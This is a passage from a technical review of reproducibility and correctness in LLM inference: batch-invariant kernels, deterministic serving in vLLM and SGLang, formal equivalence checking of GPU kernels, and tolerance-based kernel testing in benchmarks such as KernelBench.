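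To measure the effect on whole replies, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

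*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared five open models with and without batching, and found that batching directly changed the chosen token at only 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of steps. But if each step had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing, about 63 per cent of 200-token replies would contain at least one change.

### Fixing the order of additions

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each row in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiled one version of the kernel and used it for all shapes. This is slower because no single version suits every batch. In the two-core example, a kernel that always splits rows does unnecessary work on a batch of four rows, and one that never splits them leaves a core idle on a batch of one.

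Attention is harder, because each token's sum runs over all the earlier tokens, which the engine may have processed in pieces of any size. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 48 new tokens arrive when the cache already holds 80. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48. If all 128 tokens arrive together, it needs only four blocks and adds the numbers in a different order. To avoid this, Thinking Machines writes the new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts, so the kernel always reads them all as one continuous sequence.

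Long rows also have to be split among cores. The usual method is to choose the number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines instead fixes the length of each piece. With a length of 256, the same row becomes three full pieces and one of 232, and the boundaries stay the same regardless of how many tokens the engine is processing at once.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical, but inference was slower. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had put little effort into making the kernels fast.

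LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes adding the same idea to SGLang, which required changes to the scheduler as well as the kernels. SGLang processes long prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens are waiting, the first chunk takes all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so it stops 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece of 2,048. If the first prompt had been shorter, the chunk would have split the second prompt at a different point. The deterministic mode always splits a prompt at a multiple of 2,048 tokens and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

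SGLang also makes random sampling repeatable. It adds noise to each logit and picks the largest result, computing the noise from a seed that the user supplies, so the same seed gives the same token. In tests with 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, and the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode took 24 to 46 per cent longer with the two faster attention kernels, 34 per cent on average. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

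In two of those tests the normal mode also produced a single output, which shows that a short test can mislead. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports similar chance matches on a small Qwen model in bfloat16. With sequences of 512 tokens, batches of 8, 16 and 32 gave the same gap between the two leading logits as a single request did. With sequences of 384 tokens, the batch of 32 still matched, but the batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54 per cent of steps. A match at one batch size and sequence length is therefore very weak evidence that two versions always give identical output, though one mismatch is enough to prove that they differ.

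A serious test has to vary the batch in many ways. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 checks. Two rerun the same batch, fourteen change the other requests, four move the request to another row, and six change how much of the prompt comes from the cache. Each check compares the bits of the first 16 output log-probabilities, not just the text. Standard SGLang failed nine of the 26 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and its deterministic mode passed them all.

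### What the differences do to scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size alone can change a benchmark score. They ran each model with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to each question also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.71 points on the same problems.

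The 9-point standard deviation comes from a benchmark of only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin varies about as much, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although more than 90 per cent of its answers diverged somewhere. When Yuan and colleagues averaged over 64 sampled answers to each AIME problem instead of decoding greedily once, the standard deviation across configurations fell to 0.37 points. One greedy run on a small benchmark is therefore a poor way to compare two versions, and these results don't show that any configuration makes the model worse.

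The load on the server can change answers too. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B on standard SGLang at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent.

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size but not of GPU count. Engines often divide a model's matrices among several GPUs (tensor parallelism). In some layers, each GPU adds up its own share of a sum and the GPUs combine their subtotals, so moving from two GPUs to four changes the subtotals and the rounding. Zhang, Ding and colleagues solve this with a fixed tree of additions in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). Their kernel adds neighbouring pieces in pairs, then adds those results in pairs, and so on. The sums are the same whether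 one GPU does every level of the tree or four GPUs do the lower levels separately and the last two levels together.

Qwen3-8B attempted the AIME problems under twelve combinations of GPU count and batch size. On average, each prompt produced 12 different outputs with standard kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels and exactly one with the tree. The full set of changes made inference 22 to 63 per cent slower.

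### When the sampler and the trainer must agree

Reinforcement learning gives the strongest reason to require bit-for-bit identical output. In this kind of training, a model generates answers on an inference engine, a program scores them, and a separate trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. To do this, the trainer runs the model over each answer again and computes the probability of every token. The simplest form of the method, called on-policy, assumes that these probabilities match the ones the engine sampled from. If the engine and the trainer round differently, the training uses answers from a slightly different model.

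Thinking Machines tested this on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the ordinary run, the reward collapsed partway through training. At about the same time, the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer, a measure of how far apart their probability distributions are, spiked. When the two agreed bit for bit, the divergence stayed at zero and the reward did not collapse. A third run also trained smoothly without exact agreement, by correcting for the mismatch with importance weighting, which weights the updates by the ratio of the trainer's and sampler's probabilities.

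In two later experiments, training also went better when the engine and trainer agreed exactly. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, with the engine spread over four GPUs and the trainer computing each sum on one. The trained model solved 60 per cent of problems at the first attempt with standard kernels, 68 per cent with batch-invariant kernels and 73 per cent with the tree, which made the engine and trainer agree exactly. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe already known to collapse in bfloat16. With standard kernels, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2 to 8.5 per cent, but with exact agreement, training stayed stable. Both experiments used models of under two billion parameters, and Xin and colleagues chose their recipe because it collapses, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training would.

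At least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has nevertheless built its software this way. Its model report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels that give the same bits in training and inference. For decoding, DeepSeek wrote two kernels and designed the second to add numbers in the same order as the first. According to the report, the decoding overhead is negligible.

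### Cheaper ways to get the same bits

The most obvious objection to this standard is that it slows inference, and the slowdown can be much larger than Thinking Machines reported. Thinking Machines reported a loss of about 20 per cent in matrix multiplication speed compared with NVIDIA's own library. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 63 per cent on their GPU with the same batch-invariant kernels. They also showed that one request for repeatable output can slow every other request in its batch. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed repeatable output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

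LLM-42 avoids this with a method adapted from speculative decoding. The engine generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, then runs the model again over the last 32 or so tokens of each protected request in a single pass of fixed shape. Most GPU kernels give a row the same result at any position in a batch if the batch's shape doesn't change, so the second pass is reproducible bit for bit. The engine sends matching tokens to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the second pass's token, discards the later ones and continues from there. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the second pass, because rounding differences from the first pass could otherwise affect later tokens.

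Checking in longer windows takes less compute but wastes more work after a mismatch. In Gond and colleagues' tests, the engine recomputed 6.8 per cent of tokens with a window of 32 and 46 per cent with a window of 256, so LLM-42 checks short windows from several requests together. When one request in eleven was protected, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

MarginGate recomputes a token only when the gap between the two highest logits falls below a threshold, because rounding can change which token is chosen only when the two are nearly tied. On Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 4.0 triggered the check at 18.56 per cent of steps and made every test sequence match the reference. Generation took 29 per cent longer than with ordinary kernels, whereas checking every token, as LLM-42 does, took 65 per cent longer.

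However, the threshold comes from trial and error. The largest logit disturbance that Chu and colleagues measured on this model was 0.91, which implies that a threshold of about 1.8 should be safe, yet at 2.0 only 98.3 per cent of sequences matched. The method could still miss a mismatch on a prompt unlike those in the test set. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it had to check half of all steps, and the prototype was slower than checking every token.

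CoRun uses padding, which caused many of the faults in the previous section, to make output repeatable. It processes each prompt alone and then pads every decoding batch to the same number of rows, so the standard kernels always run on the same shape. On Qwen3-235B, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels alone, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the batch shape constant, but only for requests that need repeatable output.

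Xin and colleagues studied why the deterministic modes are so slow. Many fast kernels already give batch-invariant results, but the engine chooses which kernel to run, and with what settings, based on properties of the batch such as its number of tokens. Their method, Detent, finds the smallest set of batch-dependent values that it must hold constant to make this choice the same every time. It needs six for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It then tunes those values for the expected traffic. In vLLM and SGLang, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engine, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

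These figures considerably weaken the objection about overhead. However, with settings tuned for one kind of traffic, Detent took up to 4.17 times as long on another kind as it did with the right settings. Operators must also supply batch-invariant kernels.

Changing the model instead of the software has worked less well. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned models to widen the gap between the two highest logits, which cut the number of changed tokens by 35 per cent but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

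### Repeatable but wrong

A program can produce identical output on every run and still be wrong. The Gemma 4 padding fault repeated bit for bit, and a kernel that skips the end of a row will skip it on every run. Two 8-bit kernels can also give different results from each other even if each is perfectly repeatable.

A test can also compare the output with a trusted reference, as well as with itself. This works for changes that should leave the arithmetic alone, such as a new scheduler or prefix caching on a batch-invariant engine, where any changed bit is a bug. It works badly for a new kernel. For example, fused attention, the more accurate of Wu and Xu's two bfloat16 kernels, would fail a bitwise comparison with the textbook version. Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode each give the same bits at every batch size, but they produce different text because they use different kernels. To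 show that Detent was no worse, Xin and colleagues had to compare accuracy on the school mathematics problems, where the differences ranged from −0.15 to +0.53 points and were within chance.

A stricter approach is to make the order of additions part of the specification, so that every new kernel has to reproduce it, as DeepSeek's second decoding kernel does. This makes the test decisive again, but it rules out kernels that are faster or more accurate because they add in a different order. The guarantees also don't cover upgrades. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and GPU count from theirs, so an operator who buys newer GPUs may need a new reference even if nothing is broken.

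Quantisation changes the function a model computes, so no kernel can make a quantised model match the original's logits bit for bit. Testers can still require identical output by using the quantised model as its own reference. Li (2026), in *Recovering Parallelism under Fixed Numerical References in Quantized LLM Decoders*, fixes the quantised weights, their scales and the rounding rules, then tests which faster ways of running the model preserve every bit. On one NVIDIA card, kernels that handled two or four tokens at once matched the one-at-a-time result in all 16 combinations of model and operation. Kernels that handled 8, 16 or 32 tokens at once differed in all 16. Dividing the wider groups into fours restored the match, so Li could keep much of the parallel work without changing the output.

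Some quantised models fail for a reason other than the order of additions. Xin and colleagues note that certain 8-bit schemes set the scale for activations at run time, using all the requests in the batch. One unusually large value in any request then makes the rounding coarser for the whole batch. Setting the scales in advance, or separately for each token, removes this dependence on other requests. The quantised model can then repeat its own output exactly, but measuring how much worse it is than the original requires a different kind of comparison.

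## Proving that a fast kernel computes the same function

Correct kernels that reorder additions fail a bitwise comparison, so some researchers ignore rounding and try to prove that the new kernel computes the same function as the reference.

A proof covers more cases than any test could run. An FP32 number can take about 4.3 billion values, and a kernel may read thousands of these numbers. Thread timing adds more cases. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a kernel runs hundreds of threads at once. A test tries a few inputs with whatever timing the chip produces, so a data race can go undetected for a thousand runs.

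### Running a kernel on symbols

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a program that tries to prove two kernels equivalent. Volta reads both in PTX, the lowest-level NVIDIA instruction language with public documentation, so it can check kernels written by a person, a compiler or an AI model. It runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. An instruction that adds two inputs produces the formula x₀ + x₁, and at the end every output cell holds a formula.

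The worked example is softmax on four scores with four threads. In the plain version, each thread computes the exponential of one score, writes it to shared memory and waits at a barrier, which no thread may pass until all have arrived. Each thread then adds up the four exponentials and divides its own by the total.

Volta runs one thread until it reaches the barrier, then the next, and records which threads have accessed each memory address since they last synchronised. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read thread 1's exponential before thread 1 had written it, and Volta would report a data race. If all the remaining threads are waiting at barriers that can never release them, it reports a deadlock.

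Volta tries only one order of threads. Driscoll and colleagues proved that this is enough for the kernels it accepts, because every order leads to the same formulas unless the kernel has a race or a deadlock, which Volta detects. They checked the central step with Agda, a program that verifies proofs.

### How the running maximum cancels

FlashAttention computes softmax differently. To avoid overflow it has to subtract the largest score, but it reads the scores in blocks and doesn't know the largest one until the end. Online softmax therefore keeps a running maximum M and a running total D, and rescales the total whenever a larger score arrives. For each new score v, it computes

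M′ = max(M, v)

D′ = D · e^(M − M′) + e^(v − M′)

After the first score, x₀, the maximum is x₀ and the total is 1. After the second, M is the larger of x₀ and x₁, and the first token's weight is

e^(x₀ − M) / (e^(x₀ − M) + e^(x₁ − M))

Every term contains the factor e^(−M), and cancelling it leaves the plain formula, e^(x₀) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁)). When a third score arrives, the rescaling turns e^(x₀ − M) into e^(x₀ − M) · e^(M − M′) = e^(x₀ − M′), so only the new maximum remains. With scores of 2, 1 and 4, the total goes from 1 to 1.368 to 1.185, and the first weight is e^(−2) / 1.185, or 0.114. The plain formula gives 7.39 / 64.7, also 0.114.

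Volta has to do this algebra automatically. It can cross-multiply the two fractions, expand the products and check that their difference is zero. For two scores, both products expand to e^(2x₀ − M) + e^(x₀ + x₁ − M), so every term cancels.

If some terms are left over, the kernels differ unless those terms still add up to zero. Driscoll and colleagues prove that they can't when each term is a polynomial times the exponential of a different polynomial. If the sum were zero, the polynomial in front of the fastest-growing exponential would have to be zero, because that exponential eventually outweighs the others. The same argument then applies to each remaining term in turn. The proof doesn't cover maximums or exponentials inside exponentials. Volta simplifies those using rules, and it could fail to recognise that two formulas are equal.

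Z3, a general-purpose solver widely used in program verification, failed to verify the one output number tested from each FlashAttention kernel without a causal mask, even after Driscoll and colleagues added the rule that eˣ · eʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ. Volta took about 0.09 seconds to verify a typical output.

### What Volta verified

Volta finished in under three minutes on every benchmark. The times below include running both kernels on symbols and comparing the formulas.

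| Optimised kernels | Output checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six matrix multiplications from a tutorial | 64 × 64 numbers | 121–129 s |
| Three matrix multiplications by Claude Code | 32 × 32 numbers | 42–53 s |
| One AI-written convolution | 128 × 128 numbers | 46 s |
| Three versions of FlashAttention | one head, 16 queries and 512 keys | 158–163 s |
| The same three with a causal mask | one head, 16 queries and 512 keys | 4–12 s |

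Volta also found errors in published code. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial on summing numbers presents seven kernels, each faster than the last. Volta proved the first four equivalent and found data races in the other three, which rely on threads staying in step without a barrier, something NVIDIA no longer guarantees. In two open-source libraries, OpenMM and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, Volta detected five races that developers had already fixed and found none in the repaired versions.

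While checking the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues found kernels in which 64 threads read an array of 48 elements. The 16 extra threads got zeros and never used them, so the output was correct. NVIDIA's memory checker could miss these out-of-bounds reads, which might cause errors on future chips.

All of these errors involve timing or memory. No kernel in the evaluation computed a wrong formula, so the results give little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

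### Wrong formulas in production kernels

Vu and Tan (2026), in *Racer*, applied the same idea to 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new bugs.

One rediscovered bug affected vLLM's support for GPT-J, an older open model. Rotary position embeddings rotate pairs of numbers in a vector. GPT-J pairs neighbours, but vLLM's kernel paired each number in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. For a vector of four numbers, the first output should have been c·x₀ − s·x₁, where c and s are the cosine and sine of the rotation angle, but the kernel computed c·x₀ − s·x₂. The formulas differ by s(x₁ − x₂). Racer gives s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as an input that exposes the difference.

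Ordinary tests would have missed other bugs. One normalisation kernel stores 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant. To recover v, it should square this number, invert it and subtract ε, but it adds ε instead and gets v + 2ε. With a variance of 1 and ε of 0.00001, the result is 1.00002, an error that may well fall within a test's rounding tolerance. Another kernel should set every input from −0.5 to 0.5 inclusive to zero, but it leaves an input of exactly 0.5 unchanged, and random tests almost never produce that value. A third adds its result to a memory cell without clearing the cell first, so it passes whenever the cell already holds zero.

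Vu and Tan estimate that testing every possible input against an independent reference would find only 47 of the 82 bugs. Volta found nine, largely because it doesn't support many of the instructions in these kernels. The comparison favours Racer because it counts only bugs that Vu and Tan found with their own tool. Racer also rejected 499 of the kernels, about a fifth, and people had to read the code to settle six of the 82 bugs.

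### What the proofs assume

Volta needs the number of threads, the tensor sizes and every memory address in advance. A proof for 512 keys therefore doesn't cover 513, where a kernel may mishandle a partly filled tile. Volta also rejects kernels whose memory accesses depend on the data, such as those that pick the highest-scoring experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and it can't handle the square roots that normalisation layers use.

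GPUs divide a kernel's threads into blocks, each of which computes one tile of the output. Volta compares only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way, so it would miss a fault confined to the last tile. Racer compares all the blocks, but its proofs, like Volta's, hold only for the sizes the tester chose.

Both tools treat the numbers as exact. Volta models a conversion from FP32 to a smaller format as no change, so its proofs can't measure how much error quantisation introduces. In the softmax example, a score of 89 overflows the plain version even in FP32, because e⁸⁹ is larger than the biggest FP32 number, while the online version handles it without overflowing. Volta's proof that the two versions compute the same function is correct for exact numbers, but in FP32 the plain version can return NaN.

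Driscoll and colleagues give practical reasons for the choice. Most fast kernels reorder additions, so a checker that modelled rounding exactly would reject many good ones. Worst-case bounds on rounding error are no better, because contrived inputs make them huge.

The proofs also assume that everything below PTX works correctly. NVIDIA's software translates PTX into the instructions that the chip runs, and the formulas would not show a fault in that software or in the chip. The 8-bit attention kernel that found a hidden fact only 13 per cent of the time had this kind of problem. Its formula was right, but Hopper chips lost precision when adding long sums.

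### Proofs that include rounding

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) models FP32 rounding. An AI model writes a kernel from a PyTorch program, and fixed translation programs convert both into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An automatic solver tries to prove that the two are equivalent, and a second AI agent takes over if the solver fails. A separate tool, VerCors, checks for data races and invalid memory accesses.

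Such a proof shows that two kernels meet the bitwise standard of the previous section on every input, not just on a few tested ones. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same in both programs, so a proof can't use the rule eˣ · eʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ, which is false for rounded numbers. Online softmax would therefore fail this check against plain softmax, as it should, because their output bits differ.

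An experiment on 30 problems from KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch programs for AI models to turn into GPU kernels, exposed errors that tests and proofs that assume exact arithmetic can miss. But the problems are basic building blocks and the aim was not to produce fast kernels, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on a kernel like FlashAttention. The guarantee also requires PyTorch and the new kernel to use the same exponential routine, which they may not do if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU.

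An earlier system, *ProofWright* (2025), also uses language models to write the proofs. It proved that 74 per cent of the AI-written kernels on KernelBench's first level were memory-safe and free of data races, but it proved equivalence only for some kernels that process each element separately.

### Writing down what a kernel should do

A proof of equivalence takes the reference kernel as given. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, argues that engineers first need to write down a kernel's required behavior. Two kernels can both be labeled "FP8 attention" but produce different results because one sums in FP16 and the other in FP32.

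Each of Veit's contracts states which operation it covers, which inputs are allowed, what the output must satisfy, how far it may differ from a given reference, how to check it and what a violation looks like. For FlashAttention-3, Veit writes separate contracts for accuracy, shapes and repeatability. The shape contract allows vectors of length 64, 128 or 256 per attention head and requires an error for any other length, so a kernel that accepts length 96 and returns wrong numbers violates it. Each contract must come with a deliberately faulty kernel that passes basic tests, to show that the measurement can catch the fault.

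These are specifications to test against, and they prove nothing by themselves. They can also be wrong. The accuracy contract allows a relative error of 0.1 per cent in bfloat16, but rounding an exact result to bfloat16 can introduce an error of almost 0.4 per cent, so even a kernel that rounds exact results to that format would fail on some inputs.

### Checking the whole model

A compiler treats a model as a graph, with operations as nodes and tensors passing between them, and replaces parts of the graph with equivalents that run faster. For example, cutting a tensor into pieces of width 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal parts only if the tensor is 1,536 wide. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and Jain, 2025) automatically proves such replacement rules for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions. Its proofs aren't restricted to fixed sizes as Volta's are, but a compiler can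 still apply a sound rule in the wrong place.

Other tools compare the finished computational graphs. In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked models as large as Llama-3.1-405B within minutes on an ordinary machine, partly by reusing results from one layer to the next. They found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software.

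*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares a model's computation graph in Transformers with its graph in vLLM. Its tool, Emerge, runs both graphs on the same input and looks for intermediate tensors with matching values. A match suggests that two groups of operations compute the same function. Emerge turns each match into a general rule and tries to validate it, working forward until it either connects the final outputs or finds the first place where it can't.

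Emerge took between 11 and 350 seconds on five correct models. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs, including the GPT-J rotation error, and found eight new ones. One of the new bugs was in vLLM, which left out a scaling step that first-generation Qwen models need once a prompt exceeds a certain length. Two of the three known bugs that Emerge missed were in code branches that the test inputs never triggered.

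A solver proved 64 of the 86 rules that Emerge used on the five models, but the other 22 only passed random tests. The rules for fused attention kernels are among those 22, because the graph doesn't show what happens inside the kernels. Volta, which checks the inside of a kernel but not the surrounding graph, could in principle fill that gap.

Production compilers have not reached that point. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues at Google (2026) look for faults in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips and the source of one of Anthropic's serving faults. In a sample of about 200,000 production graphs, more than 40 per cent had over 10,000 operations, even counting each fused kernel as one operation, and a single fused kernel could contain up to 5,900. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases, but they did not catch every wrong result.

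Cano and colleagues generate random programs and compile real kernels in many unusual ways, then compare the outputs. This work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. The comparisons have to allow for small rounding differences.

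## Accepting small differences from a reference kernel

Cano and colleagues have to allow for rounding because two correct kernels seldom agree in every digit. Most engineers who write kernels test them in the same way, by running the new kernel and a trusted one on the same inputs and accepting the new one if no output number differs by more than a set amount.

A tolerance test, which accepts small differences from the reference, works on any kernel that runs, and it measures the arithmetic of the actual chip. A test for equal bits rejects most fast kernels because they reorder additions, and proofs over exact numbers, such as Volta's, can't show whether the rounding error has become too large. Many faults, such as a missing mask or a wrong rotation, change the output much more than rounding does, so even a loose tolerance should catch them if the test inputs trigger them.

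### The usual rule

The rule combines an absolute tolerance (atol) with a relative one (rtol). An output number passes if

|reference − output| ≤ atol + rtol × |output|

and the kernel passes if every number does. PyTorch's `allclose` function applies this rule. Nagaitsev, Grbcic and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had AI agents rewrite PyTorch models to run faster and set both tolerances to 0.01, as earlier projects had. If the reference is 5.00 and the kernel returns 5.05, the difference is 0.05 and the limit is 0.01 + 0.0505, or 0.0605, so the number passes. An output of 5.07 would fail, because it differs by 0.07 and the limit is 0.0607.

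The relative part of the tolerance is needed because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 1,000 are 4 apart, so two correct kernels can easily differ by 4 there. The absolute part is for results near zero. If large positive and negative products almost cancel, the exact answer may be 0.001 and the rounding error 0.002, so even a correct kernel can have a relative error of 200 per cent.

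A 1% tolerance is much looser in FP32, where it covers roughly 100,000 spacings between adjacent numbers, than in bfloat16, where it covers only one to three. This leaves an agent room to gain speed by lowering the precision, and Nagaitsev and colleagues' agents did so. On 30 tasks, their best method made the models 2.88 times as fast on average, or 2.12 times as fast without the solutions that lowered the precision. Nagaitsev and colleagues consider these solutions safe for the weights and inputs they tested, but say that a stronger guarantee would need more analysis. A test with small random inputs may never produce a number large enough to overflow FP16.

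### Inputs that never reach the fault

An 8-bit kernel that omits the clipping step gives wrong results on inputs above 12.7, but a test on random inputs can miss this fault even with a tolerance of zero. If a tester draws a million inputs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest will be about 5, so the faulty kernel's outputs will match a correct kernel's bit for bit.

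The remedy is to choose some inputs deliberately. For this kernel, they would include ±12.7, ±12.8, ±13 and ±100, mixed with ordinary values. A tester needs to read the kernel, or at least its specification, to know where such limits are.

The same weakness affected KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built from 250 PyTorch programs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 of the tasks before using it (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). Some of the removed tasks applied a function outside its useful range, such as relu(x − 2), which returns x − 2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If no test input exceeds 2, the right answer is always zero, and a kernel that only writes zeros will pass. Other tasks had answers that didn't depend on the input. For example, the mean of a softmax over N numbers is always 1/N, because the outputs add up to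 1.

METR also points out that KernelBench tests each kernel at one fixed shape. A kernel that ignores the last few tokens of a partly filled tile will pass if the fixed shape fills every tile.

### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

METR also removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors would probably decide the result. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) found in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that the problem remained in a later version of KernelBench, although its tolerance was much tighter, at 0.0001 for both parts.

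The task is to compute a softmax over rows of 393,216 random scores between 0 and 1. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, and none can be larger than e/393,216, or about 0.000007. The absolute tolerance is 14 times that upper limit, so a kernel that returns all zeros passes whatever random scores the test draws.

Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench also accepted three kernels with less obvious faults. One lacked a barrier it needed, so its threads raced, another skipped half of the outputs, and the third stored every result one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, where the correct outputs are larger, the kernel that skipped outputs was wrong by up to 0.00077 and the one that shifted them by up to 0.00065, both well outside the tolerance.

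Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes enlarging the inputs so that kernels run long enough to time reliably. The runtime of a simple activation function rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. But larger inputs can also mean wider softmax rows, which have smaller outputs, so a fixed absolute tolerance allows larger relative errors.

Wafer, which builds AI agents for this kind of work, reports a similar failure by its own agent. A softmax kernel for AMD's MI300X chip requested 256 bytes more shared memory than the chip allows. The software launched it anyway, and the kernel read uninitialised memory and returned garbage, which still passed with both tolerances at 0.001. The run time revealed the error, because 0.020 milliseconds was too short for the arithmetic.

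The absolute tolerance is better set to a small fraction of the output's typical size, such as its root mean square, than to zero. A tolerance of zero would catch the all-zero kernel but would reject correct kernels wherever large products cancel. In the softmax task, a tolerance of 1 per cent of the root mean square would be about 0.000000025, and all four faulty kernels would fail.

### Correct kernels that fail

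A tolerance can also be too tight. Another KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output is the sum of about a million products. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook kernel that adds the products from left to right. It differed from PyTorch's result by up to 53.5 and failed. They then changed only the summation method, using Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost in each addition and adds them back. The largest difference fell to about 0.03.

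The first result may not be a false alarm, though Martínez and Sorensen count it as one because the textbook kernel computes the right function. If the inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the softmax task, each output would be about 262,000. FP32 numbers of that size are 0.03 apart, so the Kahan version differed from PyTorch by about one spacing and the textbook version by about 1,700 spacings. PyTorch's answer was very probably the accurate one, and a user who chooses FP32 may well want a test that rejects the textbook kernel.

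Their second example is a better case of a false alarm. Five matrix multiplications that the AI agent wrote in Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels, failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. By default, Triton's matrix multiplication shortens the fraction of each FP32 input from 23 bits to 10, because the chip can multiply the shortened numbers much faster. When Martínez and Sorensen asked for full FP32 multiplication, all five kernels passed but ran considerably slower. Whether the fast version is acceptable depends on how much accuracy the user needs. KernelBench's tasks don't specify that, and Veit's kernel contracts are meant to fill this gap.

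### Measuring the tolerance instead of choosing it

FlashAttention's test suite bases its error limit on the textbook kernel's error instead of using a fixed number. It computes attention in higher precision as the reference, then runs the textbook kernel in the 16-bit format on the same inputs and records that kernel's largest error. The fused kernel's error may be up to twice as large. If the textbook kernel is off by at most 0.02, the limit for the fused kernel is 0.04.

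This limit adjusts to the size of the outputs. For correct values of 0.0000025, a 16-bit textbook kernel would typically be off by about 0.00000001, so a kernel that returned zeros would fail by a wide margin. But the largest error in the tensor sets the limit for the whole tensor. If one output is near 1,000 and the rest are near 1, the limit may be several units, and the small outputs could all be wrong and still pass. Like any other test, this one also depends on its inputs.

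Developers test whole models as well as single kernels. The Transformers library's tests run the same small model with each of the library's attention kernels and compare the results within fixed tolerances, which are looser for 16-bit formats than for FP32. vLLM's tests generate text greedily with both Transformers and vLLM and compare the replies token by token. At the first mismatch, each program's token must appear on the other's short list of most probable tokens. The comparison ends there because the two replies then continue from different texts.

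vLLM's rule deals sensibly with near-ties. In the case that Yuan and colleagues reported, where one configuration chose "know" and the other "have", either word would pass. It is also a lenient rule. A fault could move 20 per cent of the probability from one token to another and still leave both on the list, and a fault that needs a long context will not show in a short reply.

Newer engines may be tested less thoroughly. *MemVanta* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that runs quantised models on ordinary processors using about half as much memory as llama.cpp. The project tests the tokenizer and checks that a model runs at all. It does not yet compare each layer with a reference or set tolerances on the logits, though both are planned.

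### Two correct kernels that never agree

Engineers who use tolerances assume that small numerical differences are harmless and that harmful faults cause large ones. Teng-Ruei Chen tested both assumptions on INT8 layers, which store weights and activations as whole numbers from −128 to 127.

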